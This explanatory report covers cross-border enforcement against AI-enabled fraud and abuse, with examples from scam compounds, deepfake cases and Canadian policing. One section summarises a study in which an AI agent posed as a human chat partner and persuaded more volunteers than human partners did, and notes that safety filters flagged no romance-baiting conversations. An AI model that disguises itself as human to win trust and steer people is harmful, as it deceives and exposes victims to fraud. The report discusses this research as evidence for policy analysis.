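# Jurisdictional fragmentation in enforcement against AI-enabled harms

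## Why can a harm cross borders when the power to stop it cannot?

Jurisdictional fragmentation is the division of legal power over one harm among authorities that each control only part of the territory, people or evidence involved. A common example is a fraud run from one country against a victim in another. The police in the victim's country have a complaint and some bank records, while the police in the offender's country have the power to make an arrest. The companies whose services connected the two people may be subject to other governments.

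An AI-enabled harm can take three forms. The AI system may be the offender's tool, as when a fraudster uses face-swapping software to impersonate someone on a video call. It may be the unlawful product, as when a company sells an app that turns ordinary photographs of real women into fake nudes. Or it may act as an agent that causes the damage, as when a program breaks into a stranger's computer while carrying out a task it was given. The form determines whether an investigator looks for the person using the tool, the seller of the product, or whoever set the agent running, who may have intended no harm.

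### Rules, courts and force

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three powers. The power to make rules lets a state apply its law to some conduct. The power to judge lets its courts hear a case about that conduct. The power to enforce lets it use compulsion, such as a search, an arrest, a seizure, a fine or a blocking order. *Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2014) treats the three as a sequence, since a state that makes a rule normally wants it applied and enforced too. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) uses only two categories and includes judging in the others. Keeping judging separate is useful because a court can have the power to try a case even when the defendant cannot be brought before it.

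The classic case on how far these powers reach arose from a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus hit the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas and cut it in two, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the French officer who had been on watch, Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested, and the two governments agreed to ask the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, whether international law allowed Turkey to prosecute him.

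France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law giving it authority over a foreigner's act on a foreign ship. Turkey argued that it could act unless a rule forbade it. The Court sided with Turkey in 1927 on the President's casting vote after the judges split six to six, as one of the six dissenters recorded (Moore, in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*). It left states wide discretion to make rules and judge cases about acts committed abroad. But it limited where they could enforce those rules. Unless some rule permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

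Turkey could try Demons because he came ashore there. If the Lotus had sailed to Marseille instead, Turkey's law and courts would have been the same, and the same eight people would have died, but Turkey could not have arrested him unless France handed him over.

The restriction on force still holds, but the freedom to make rules is no longer as broad as the Court described. According to van Benthem and colleagues, states now accept that a government needs some recognised link before it applies its law to foreigners abroad, and other states do object when the link is too weak. Territory is the main link, and a state may claim an offence that somebody either began or completed on its soil. The Court relied on the place of completion in the case against Demons, because the deaths took place on a Turkish ship, which it treated as Turkish territory. Canadian law similarly treats an offence as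 committed in Canada if some part of it took place there, according to a comment on a later case (TheCourt.ca's *Hape*). For online conduct, the place of completion has become the more useful test, because an offender can choose where a server sits and a cloud company may store one set of data across several countries.

Nationality is another link, and hardly anyone disputes that a state may regulate what its own citizens do abroad. Jurisdiction based on the *victim's* citizenship is less well established, and the Court expressly left that question open in 1927. States may also act against foreign threats to their vital interests, and against a few crimes, such as genocide, that any state may prosecute.

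Effects are the loosest basis for jurisdiction. A state relying on them claims jurisdiction over conduct that took place entirely abroad because the consequences within its territory are substantial. This approach is traditionally associated with competition law, and scholars often place the EU's data protection regulation under it as well. It is a problem online because almost any conduct has some effect almost anywhere, and no one has settled how large the effect must be.

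So several states may have a good claim to regulate the same fraud, and customary international law has no rule for ranking them. The newest attempt to bring order is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. Canada became its 79th signatory in July 2026 (Dandurand, *Moving Forward with the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2026), but signing does not bind a state to the treaty. The United Nations explains that it takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification, and Việt Nam's, in April 2026, was only the third (Việt Nam News, *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*). The text (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025) is still a good guide to what governments were willing to agree on. Article 22 lets a state claim jurisdiction over an offence based on territory, the offender's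 nationality or the victim's. Where claims overlap, it asks the states to consult one another. Article 5 repeats the old restriction that a state may not use the treaty to carry out functions on another state's territory that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities.

The host state's consent lifts the restriction, as a Canadian case shows. In February 1998, officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's national force, went to the Turks and Caicos Islands to investigate a businessman they suspected of money laundering. The local head of criminal investigations agreed to help if they worked under his authority, and he stood lookout while they filmed the locks and alarms at the man's office (TheCourt.ca's *The Charter's Unstated Territorial Limits* (2007)). They had no warrant, which they would have needed in Canada. In *R v Hape*, the majority of the Supreme Court of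 Canada held that Canadian law, including the constitution, "cannot be enforced in another state's territory without the other state's consent" (vLex's *R. v. Hape (L.R.)*). The majority concluded that Canada's Charter of Rights would therefore rarely apply to Canadian police working abroad, though a trial judge could still exclude evidence that made a trial unfair. TheCourt.ca called this a false dilemma because Parliament could require a Canadian warrant in addition to the host's consent.

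The territorial rule hinders detectives, but as that dispute shows, it also protects people. It keeps a foreign police force from searching a dissident's flat in Toronto, for example. When a government waives the rule, someone has to decide whose safeguards protect the person under investigation.

The rule that a state needs consent to use its power in another country is harder to apply to data than to ships or offices, because police may not know which country holds a file and so cannot tell whose consent to seek. Many police forces therefore serve a production order, a binding order to hand over data, on a company within their reach, even if the data is on a server elsewhere. Van Benthem and colleagues leave open whether this counts as using power abroad, and think it is too early to say that customary international law has changed.

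### How one state asks another for help

An authority that cannot act abroad has to ask a foreign authority for help. The simplest way is informal contact between police forces, such as an officer calling a counterpart to share a name or check whether an address is real. The Department of Justice Canada tells police to check first whether they need a formal request at all (*Mutual Legal Assistance Requests Made by Canada*). Taking a statement from a willing witness or getting a public document, for instance, requires no compulsion. But informal contact cannot force anyone to cooperate, including a bank or messaging company that refuses to open its records.

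A state that needs compulsion abroad usually relies on mutual legal assistance (MLA), in which it formally asks another state to gather evidence or take other legal steps for a criminal case. The request goes from one state's central authority, the national office that sends, receives and checks these requests, to the other's. The second state's police and courts then carry it out under their own law, often slowly. Department of Justice Canada's *About the International Assistance Group* defines extradition as one country's surrender of an accused or convicted person to another for trial or punishment. Some states will not surrender their own citizens. Under article 37 of the Convention, a state that refuses on that ground alone must, if asked, put the case before its own prosecutors.

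Extradition and mutual legal assistance (MLA) commonly depend on dual criminality, which means the conduct must be a crime in both the requesting and the requested state. The Convention requires dual criminality for extradition, except where a state's law lets it waive the condition, and allows a state to refuse MLA without it. The condition is met even if one country calls the conduct fraud and the other calls it theft by deception.

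New crimes may not pass this test as easily as old ones. Article 16 of the Convention requires states to criminalise the sharing of intimate images without consent, but it defines such an image as a "visual recording" that was private at the time of recording. A fake nude generated from a holiday photograph arguably records nothing private. A state could therefore comply fully with article 16, leave fake nudes of adults lawful, and then decline another state's request for evidence about them.

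Enforcement is also divided within countries, though less severely. Canada has one Criminal Code, but its local, provincial and federal police forces each have their own territory or remit. Under section 487 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), a justice's search warrant is good anywhere in Canada, but the officer who carries it out must have authority in that place. A constable from a small Ontario town who traces a suspect to Vancouver therefore needs an officer with powers in Vancouver to carry out a search there. In the United States, the states also write their own criminal laws, so both the law and the police can change at a state line. Unlike the world as a whole, a country has a national legislature and national courts that can settle the matter when local authorities cannot.

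### One fraud, five countries

Suppose a retired bookkeeper in a Canadian town spends some weeks chatting on a messaging service with a man who says he is an engineer. When she grows suspicious, he calls her on video, using an AI face-swapping tool so that his face matches his photographs. She sends him $80,000 in cryptocurrency. The man works in a scam compound, a guarded site where workers, many of them trafficked, run online fraud at scale. The compound, the messaging service, the exchange that received the money and the company that sells the AI tool are in four different foreign countries. None of the three companies has staff, offices or money in Canada.

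| Point in the case | Who may make rules | Who may judge | Who may compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, her phone and her bank | Canada | Canadian courts | Canada |
| Caller and his managers | Compound's country; Canada, where the loss fell; each person's country of citizenship | Courts of any of these, once they have the accused | Compound's country |
| Messaging service's records | Service's home country; Canada, for service offered there | Courts of both | Service's home country |
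| Exchange account holding the money | Exchange's home country; Canada, over the proceeds of the fraud | Courts of both | Exchange's home country |
| Seller of the face-swapping tool | Seller's home country; Canada, if it treats the sale as part of the fraud or regulates by effects | Courts of both, if the seller appears or the law allows trial in absence | Seller's home country |

Canada appears in every row of the first two columns of powers and only once in the last. Plenty of law covers this fraud, but five governments each hold only one piece of the power to compel. Canada may have a rule that lets it order a foreign messaging service to produce a customer's details, and article 27 of the Convention would require its parties to create such a rule for any provider serving their territory. But an order is hard to enforce against a company with nothing to lose in Canada.

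The four foreign governments can use their powers on Canada's behalf, but how much fragmentation harms the case depends on the result sought. A complete result, with the caller arrested, the money frozen, the records secured and the tool off the market, requires help from all four. If each request independently had a 70 percent chance of success (a figure chosen only for illustration), all four would succeed about 24 percent of the time. But the victim may care mainly about her money, and for that the exchange's country matters far more than the other three.

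The law also supports some of these requests better than others. Article 13 of the Convention covers deception through a computer system that causes somebody to part with property. That fits the video call, so dual criminality should not be an obstacle between parties. A request about the tool is harder to support, because article 11 requires states to criminalise dealing in programs designed for hacking, illegal interception and interference with data or systems, but not programs designed for fraud. The seller might still count as an accomplice under article 19 if prosecutors could prove the necessary intent. If the seller advertises the tool as harmless fun with faces, authorities in its home country may see no crime to investigate.

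### Four obstacles that look alike

*Fighting Tech-Fueled Crime*, by the IMF lawyer El Khoury (2025), lists jurisdictional barriers as one of several causes, along with legacy systems, procedural constraints and under-resourced agencies, though people tend to blame borders when a case like this one fails. This section separates four obstacles because each has a different remedy.

The first is a lack of legal power. Canadian police have no authority to raid the compound, however strong their evidence. The second is a lack of evidence. Police in the compound's country may have every power they need but no complaint, victim or bank record to justify using it. The third is a lack of capacity. The town's police may have one officer who handles fraud and nobody who can trace cryptocurrency, and the foreign office that receives their request may be no better equipped. The Convention also makes the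 requested state pay the ordinary costs of MLA, even if its own residents have lost nothing. The fourth is a possible lack of political will, because officials in the compound's country may profit from it or have other priorities.

One way to separate the problems caused by fragmentation from other enforcement problems is to imagine the whole case taking place inside Canada. The problem of legal power would largely disappear, as would much of the difficulty with evidence, but the officer who cannot trace cryptocurrency would still be unable to trace it. Fragmentation did not cause the problems that would remain, and a new treaty will not fix them. El Khoury's own example supports this. The US Department of Justice, which has the staff and the tools, tracked thousands of wallets used to defraud more than 400 victims and seized $225 million.

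Political will is the hardest of the four to observe, because a reluctant government can blame any of the others. The Convention allows a state to refuse MLA that it considers likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security or "other essential interests", and to postpone help that would interfere with its own investigation. The state must give reasons for a refusal, but a government shielding offenders can cite the same clause as one with an honest objection. Better evidence is how the same government acts when it wants a result, for example when the victims are its own citizens or a powerful neighbour is pressing it.

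## What does AI change about crime that crosses borders?

AI makes it easier for offenders to get past obstacles that used to protect people in other countries, such as a language they could not write or a face they could not show. The retired bookkeeper could still have lost her $80,000 without any face-swapping tool, because romance fraudsters were taking money from strangers abroad long before such tools existed, usually by finding excuses to avoid a video call. AI does not change the legal position, and the same five countries hold the same powers.

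### Language

The most direct evidence comes from people who worked in scam compounds. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT daily.

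Workers in scam compounds used ChatGPT for routine writing. They pasted in a rough draft and asked for a fluent version in the style of, say, an upper-class professional, or pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply. ChatGPT also let them write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. The syndicates had at first targeted mostly Chinese speakers, according to Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. A compound that can write in many languages can also spread its victims over many countries, so each police force sees only a few of them.

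Managers told workers to avoid Chinese AI models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. Chinese police cannot simply order an American company to hand over its records, so the managers were choosing a supplier by jurisdiction. Thirty of the 34 insiders also mentioned using a VPN, which hides the user's location, so the company could not easily tell which country the requests came from.

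Translation has not replaced human speakers, though. Tabla also reports that recruiters still advertise for staff who speak German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and other European languages, perhaps because phone calls still need a fluent speaker. Gressel and colleagues found their 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the interviews show that AI use was normal where those people worked but don't give a rate for the whole industry.

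### Faces and voices

AI weakens two ways of checking the identity of someone in another place. People who meet online often use a video call, and banks compare a customer's face with an identity document.

Most of the insiders said that brief "verification" calls using face-swapping software were routine. Some operators still used human stand-ins, which suggests that the software mainly replaces a trick the compounds already used. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes dark-web tools that can clone a voice or face from seconds of genuine recording. It also describes a rise in fake kidnappings in which criminals send relatives AI-generated images of a loved one. Individual voice cases are harder to confirm, because the victim may have heard a stranger rather than a clone. The criminologist Maras notes in *AI crime* that victims report hearing a relative screaming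 or asking for help, but that AI manipulation is often only suspected.

INTERPOL (2026) reports from Africa that criminals combine real personal data with fabricated details to create identities that pass biometric checks, and have used these identities to open bank accounts, take out mobile loans and register SIM cards. Foreign fraudsters who want a bank account in the victim's country have usually needed somebody there to open it. If they can open one remotely under an invented name, the police can still freeze the account but may find nobody local to arrest.

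The best-known deepfake fraud hit Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the fakes from public footage. Police had announced no arrests when Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim.

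The fraud exploited the company's spread across borders. Staff in Hong Kong were used to taking instructions from Britain and could not check them in person. But the victim, the five accounts and the police were all in Hong Kong, so the authorities there had full power over the first step in moving the money. They could not stop the transfers because nobody raised the alarm until they had gone through.

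### Fewer workers per victim

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 260 of them (87 percent) found victims and built their trust, almost entirely by text. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. In principle, a language model could do most of the division's work.

None of the 34 insiders in the study by Gressel and colleagues reported a scam compound that had handed the whole trust-building stage to software, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. Fewer than 35 percent mentioned trials in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once. The cost comparison dates from 2025 at the latest. Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices to reverse it, and they expected raids on compounds to push syndicates towards automation too. In July 2026, McPherson reported for Reuters that the UN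 Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) expected criminal groups to adopt agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

Automation matters for jurisdiction because a scam compound has a fixed location, so the government that controls the territory can raid it. Workers who escape can testify. They come from at least 80 countries and territories, according to *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026), so many governments have a reason to press for action. If a dozen people with software could do the work of 300, they could work from a few rented flats and move to another country when the police took an interest. With fewer captives to rescue, foreign governments would also have less reason to act.

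Gressel and colleagues ran a small experiment comparing an AI agent with people to see how well it could do a scammer's job. They recruited volunteers from one university's community and its networks and told them that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was human and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but without any romance. The agent split its messages into bursts, added typos, waited before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, in place of the fake investment platform a scammer would push.

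Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more than the human one on the combined trust score (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. For the app, 46 percent (ten people) complied with the AI and 18 percent (four people) with the human.

A gap of six people suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. If the four who obeyed the human were all among the ten who obeyed the AI, a sign test shows that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100. If the two groups did not overlap, the figure rises to about 18 in 100. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some of the gap may come from the apps themselves. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues accept that experienced scammers would probably do better. But the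 AI models dated from early 2025 or before, and today's are much stronger. Overall, the results suggest that software could already do about as well as people in the stage that employs most of a compound's workers. The experiment did not test whether software could persuade people to hand over their savings, a job that insiders said managers reserved for their best people.

AI companies, many of them in countries with capable police, could in principle notice when scammers use their products, but they may have no evidence of fraud to report if the product only helps with translation or a kind reply. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of them. Each message looked like ordinary friendly conversation.

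### Abuse images without contact

Making child sexual abuse material used to require access to a child, either in person or through online coercion. Offenders can now make it with image generators without contacting a child, which removes much of the evidence police would normally trace, such as travel, messages or a payment to somebody near the victim.

Maras recounts that Operation Cumberland, which involved 19 countries, led in 2025 to the arrest of numerous people linked to an online platform dedicated to AI-generated abuse material. Inshik Sim, who coordinated UNODC's 2026 report, told journalists of "a huge jump in AI-generated child sexual images" spreading through encrypted services, according to Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech to build* (2026). Sim gave no count, so the size of the jump is unknown.

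These images also make it harder to say where a crime took place. If an offender in one country alters a photograph of a real child in another, the child's country has a victim but may have no contact, travel or payment to investigate. If the image shows no real child, there may be no victim's country, and investigators may spend time searching for a child who does not exist. For images of adults, the problem is worse because countries have different laws on fake nudes. Images that people made with the chatbot Grok later caused these problems for many authorities at once.

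### How much money is involved

UNODC estimates that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. The Associated Press, AFP and Reuters reported this range without explaining the method, so it is unclear from their coverage how much of the total comes from police records and how much from an allowance for the many victims who never report.

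Losses probably grew substantially between 2023 and 2025, though by less than UNODC's figures suggest. UNODC (2024) put losses for 2023 at $18 billion to $37 billion, and Tabla reports that 2025 losses were at least triple that. But the 2023 estimate covered only East and Southeast Asia, so some of the increase comes from adding Australia and New Zealand.

Estimates of the money involved in scams and fraud measure different things. The UN human rights office puts the yearly revenue of scam operations at about $64 billion worldwide, including more than $43.8 billion in the Mekong region, according to the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI, 2026). INTERPOL cites $442 billion for all financial fraud worldwide in 2025, an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group. Dividing the first worldwide figure by the second would not give a meaningful share, because the first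 is offenders' revenue from scams and the second is victims' losses to every kind of financial fraud.

None of these figures measures AI crime, though people readily treat them as if they did. The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the UNODC report, *AI-Driven Scam Gangs Cause $88 Billion in Losses Across Asia-Pacific* (2026), that attributes the whole sum to AI and says the gangs used agentic systems in 2025. An AI system wrote the entry, and it conflicts with Reuters' account, in which UNODC expected the gangs to adopt such systems. McPherson also reports that UNODC called corruption, rather than AI, the "primary enabler".

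### What share belongs to AI

The FBI comes closest to counting AI-enabled crime. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. For the first time, the FBI reported separately on complaints linked to AI, which numbered 22,364, with losses of $893 million. IC3 treats AI as a tool rather than a type of crime, so the same complaint can count as both investment fraud and AI-related.

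| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | Over $30 million | About 1% |
| Romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The totals by type come from IC3, and the AI figures for email and romance fraud come from SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). In business email compromise, criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to get an employee to send money. The Arup loss would nearly equal all the AI-related losses from business email compromise that Americans reported in 2025, so one large case could change that row greatly.

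SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because a complaint counts only if the person who files it mentions AI. Most victims cannot know whether the offender used AI. If the bookkeeper's engineer had skipped the video call and used ChatGPT only to polish his messages, she would have had no reason to mention AI in a complaint. The count can also include frauds that involved no AI. A fake fund may promise profits from an AI trading program, and if a victim repeats that promise to the FBI, the complaint could be counted as AI-related even if the offender used no AI.

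Police agencies that use different methods get very different estimates of how much crime involves AI. INTERPOL says that AI enables 55 percent of reported cybercrime in Africa. Its assessment draws on survey data from 36 countries and on data from security companies, some of which sell protection against these attacks. The FBI's figure for the United States is 2.2 percent of complaints. Africa and the United States differ, but AI is unlikely to be 25 times as common in one as in the other. The FBI is probably counting what victims noticed, while INTERPOL is reporting a much broader judgement about how offenders work. Maras notes that there is no common definition of AI crime or standard way of recording it.

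Even a perfect count of frauds that involved AI would not show how much loss AI caused. A scammer who uses ChatGPT every day might have stolen the same money with a phrasebook and a bilingual colleague. According to Gressel and colleagues, language models became the scam compounds' main tool for writing text only in 2024. UNODC estimated losses of at least $18 billion for 2023, so the industry was already large before it relied on these tools. Losses have risen since, but the compounds have also recruited more widely and spread to new regions, and nobody has separated the effects of these changes from those of AI.

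The only counted figure for AI's share of losses is about 4 percent, and it covers only losses that Americans reported to the FBI. Based on the interviews, AI probably now plays some part in most fraud from the large compounds, though often a minor one such as correcting a sentence. No one has a defensible estimate of what share of losses would disappear without AI tools, and the evidence gives no reason to think that share is close to UNODC's full estimate.

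## Why do local and provincial police struggle with these cases?

The bookkeeper will probably take her complaint to her town's police, who can reach only her and her bank. Even if the caller lived two provinces away instead of overseas, her local force would have to pay for an investigation that, if it succeeded, would end in an arrest by another force.

### From the front desk upward

Canadians can report a fraud to municipal, provincial or federal police, or to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, which collects reports from across the country. The telecoms regulator (the CRTC) takes reports of spam, the Competition Bureau takes complaints about misdescribed goods, and Cybertip.ca takes reports of online child abuse. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 7—Combatting Cybercrime* (2024) lists these and several others. The Anti-Fraud Centre gathers intelligence and assists police,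 but a police force still has to take the case.

The force that receives the complaint decides whether to investigate, and it has reasons not to. *Unveiling the Complexity of Cross-Border Fraud*, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's summary of research by Mark Button and colleagues, describes low priority and thin resources. It also notes that a fraudster can send mass emails at almost no cost, while the investigator has to work through slow legal procedures and foreign languages. Police also classify complaints by their own local categories, so two forces may record the same scheme differently.

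Small forces see too few of these cases to get good at them. Statistics Canada (2025) put the rate of police-reported cybercrime in 2024 at 225 incidents per 100,000 people. At that rate, a town of 20,000 would record about 45 a year, including fraud, extortion and child abuse images. Few towns could justify a full-time specialist for the handful that involve cryptocurrency, and giving every officer authority across Canada would not change that.

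Police can get records from another province with a production order, which has effect throughout Canada under the Criminal Code. A judge in Ontario, for example, can order a company in British Columbia to hand over a customer's details. The officer still needs time to prepare the application and enough evidence to support it. Bill C-22, which the House of Commons passed on 18 June 2026 and sent to the Senate, would reduce the evidence required. Police could compel a company to identify a subscriber on "reasonable grounds to suspect", according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026). That would help most when the suspect uses a Canadian phone or internet company.

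Police can drop a complaint even when they have the legal means to pursue it. The victim's force may think the suspect's force should act, while the suspect's force has no local victim asking it to. Often no rule requires either force to take the case.

### Losses that nobody adds up

Suppose a group steals $8,000 from each of 400 Canadians, or $3.2 million in all. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police estimates that Canadians report only 5 to 10 percent of fraud and cybercrime (RCMP 2025). At that rate, police would hear from 20 to 40 victims. If those victims live in different towns, each force would have one complaint about $8,000. Even an office that collected every report in the country would see losses of only $160,000 to $320,000.

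The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre treats a cybercrime as high priority when the victim has lost $10,000 or more. In the 2022–23 fiscal year, it logged more than 87,000 reports of potential fraud and judged that more than 28,000 involved cybercrime. Of those, 3,257 met the threshold, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. None of the 400 victims in the example lost enough to meet it.

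A threshold is a reasonable way to ration a few investigators, but this one is based on the harm to a single victim, not the size of the group responsible. An $8,000 payment to a cryptocurrency wallet that appears in 30 other complaints is a better lead than an isolated loss of $50,000. Someone has to compare wallets, phone numbers and bank accounts across complaints made to different forces to find that link. Repeated wording can also connect complaints, but it is probably less useful now that a language model can write a different script for each victim.

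Canada was slow to build a system for making these comparisons. The auditors found that the RCMP's National Cybercrime Coordination Centre, which supports police forces across the country, relied on several computer systems and manual work, and had only a limited ability to link reports across Canadian police databases. The RCMP received $69.5 million in 2020 for a replacement due by March 2023, but later delayed full delivery to March 2025.

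### What the Canadian auditors found

The auditors concluded that the RCMP and the other federal bodies they examined lacked the capacity to enforce the law against cybercrime effectively. They could match only 196 of the 3,257 high-priority complaints, or 6 percent, to any follow-up. The bookkeeper's $80,000 loss would have been a high-priority complaint. The Anti-Fraud Centre kept complaints and follow-up in separate systems, and staff rarely linked them by hand, so police may have acted on some of the others. But the centre could not show that anybody had.

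The first section's test of imagining the whole case under one authority helps sort the other findings. The causes in the right-hand column are judgements based on the auditors' explanations.

| What the auditors found | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
| In 10 of 34 cases, local police never confirmed that they had passed on the coordination centre's warning to a victim | Divided authority |
| The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which helps organisations, did not answer or forward 1,870 online reports that it judged to be from individuals | Divided authority, reinforced by privacy rules |
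| The coordination centre did not forward 7 of 26 foreign requests to Canadian police | Unclear, as the files gave no reason |
| About 30 percent of posts in the RCMP's cybercrime unit were vacant in January 2024 | Too few trained staff, which officials blamed mainly on pay |
| Only 3 of 36 cases given to that unit had a completed form for ranking their importance | Poor management |
| The CRTC opened six cybercrime-linked investigations in three years, against about 75,000 linked reports in 2022–23 alone | Mostly the regulator's own caution |

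Divided authority caused the most harm at the CRTC, which enforces anti-spam law through civil penalties and says that privacy rights limit what it can tell criminal investigators. In December 2021, someone reported to its spam centre an offer involving child sexual exploitation material. The CRTC told that person to contact the police but did not contact them itself. The auditors informed the RCMP in April 2024. In another case, the CRTC had seized devices from a suspect whom a police force was also investigating. When it learned that police were about to serve a warrant for the devices, it decided to delete the data early with the owner's consent. It then told the police that it had deleted the data when it had not yet done so.

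On this evidence, understaffing and poor record-keeping account for at least as much of the trouble as divided authority. But the auditors examined federal bodies and saw local police mainly through those bodies' files, so they could not have counted the complaints that two local forces each left to the other.

### What Canada has changed since

In November 2025 the RCMP launched a single national website for reporting cybercrime and fraud, an idea that federal bodies had discussed for years. Reports go to one central collection, which should make it easier to find 20 or 40 related complaints. The RCMP still tells victims to report to their local police as well, so the local force's decision matters as much as before.

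The national centres have also been busier. In the year to March 2025, the Anti-Fraud Centre's reporting system received more than 108,000 victim reports, according to the RCMP's *2024-25 Departmental results report*. The coordination centre sent more than 370 notifications to local police, and over 1,900 organisations received warnings as a result. These figures measure activity, not whether a larger share of serious complaints now leads to an investigation.

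The RCMP, which also serves as the local police in much of Canada under contract, remains understaffed. Auditors told a parliamentary committee that it needed at least 3,400 more officers as of September 2025, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Vacancy rates were critical in nine of the eleven provinces and territories it serves under contract. A better website will bring more complaints to stations that already lack officers.

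The government's larger proposal is a new Financial Crimes Agency with its own police officers. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-29 and Canada's Proposed Financial Crimes Agency*, it would be separate from the existing federal and provincial agencies but work alongside them. Its officers could make arrests and seek search warrants, and its commissioner could open a case without a request from a local force. The RCMP already has these powers, but the new agency would be devoted to financial crime. Provincial prosecutors could still take the agency's cases to court, though the federal Attorney General could take over a prosecution, for example where the offence crossed provincial or national borders. Department of Finance Canada's *Minister Champagne highlights Spring Economic Update measures to fight financial crimes* (2026) gives the proposed budget as $352.7 million over five years,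 plus $46.2 million for federal prosecutors. The bill went to a Commons committee on 18 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-29, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026).

The power to take over prosecutions would let one prosecution service handle a case that spans several provinces, and the money would help with staffing if the agency can recruit people the RCMP could not. The agency would help less with small losses, because it would set its own criteria and concentrate on "serious and complex" crimes. The 400 thefts of $8,000 would qualify only after somebody had shown that one group committed them all.

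### One complaint centre and thousands of American forces

The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, gives the public one national place to report online crime. IC3 reviews complaints for connections among them and refers them to federal, state and local agencies, which choose whether to act, but it does not investigate. Complaints rose from 859,532 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025, and about 453,000 of the 2025 complaints concerned cyber-enabled fraud, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

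Losses averaged about $40,000 in the 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, roughly double the average for all complaints. A few huge losses pull up an average like this, and many victims lose far less. Still, AI-related complaints are few enough, and their average losses large enough, that analysts could examine them as a group.

IC3 also has a Recovery Asset Team, which the law firm Alston & Bird cites as part of the FBI's enforcement work. The team asks banks to freeze a fraudulent transfer before the money moves on. It can alert the bank before anyone decides which police force owns the case, so it avoids the delay that local investigators face. The process depends on the victim reporting quickly, which did not happen in the Arup case.

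In FBI-led cyber task forces, local officers investigate alongside FBI agents and usually receive federal authority as deputies, so they can work across state lines. The FBI contributes specialists, equipment and its contacts abroad. In return, the local force gives up an officer for much of the week, which a department with one fraud detective may be unable to do.

The Internet Crimes Against Children task forces share staff in a similar way, but they also have a good system for deciding who takes a case. The US Department of Justice funds 61 of them, which together cover the country, and pays for training and forensic equipment. American technology companies must report child sexual abuse material they find on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house. The center tries to work out where the suspect is and sends the report to the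 task force for that area, which can make the arrest.

Fraud has no equivalent. Gressel and colleagues found that safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations they tested, so a company may have nothing to report. The victim usually learns of the crime first and cannot say where the offender is. If the offender is in a scam compound in Myanmar, no American task force covers that area.

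### Sexual images without a law or a suspect

Local police can also fail because the conduct was not clearly a crime. Suppose that in 2025 a man in Halifax used a colleague's holiday photograph to make a fake nude of her and sent it around their office. Police would have had the victim, the suspect and the evidence in one city. But Canada's offence of distributing an intimate image covered a "visual recording" of a person in circumstances where she could expect privacy. A fake nude arguably falls outside that wording, and outside the UN Convention's. Unless the man's behaviour was also another offence, such as criminal harassment, prosecutors would have had a weak case however many officers were available.

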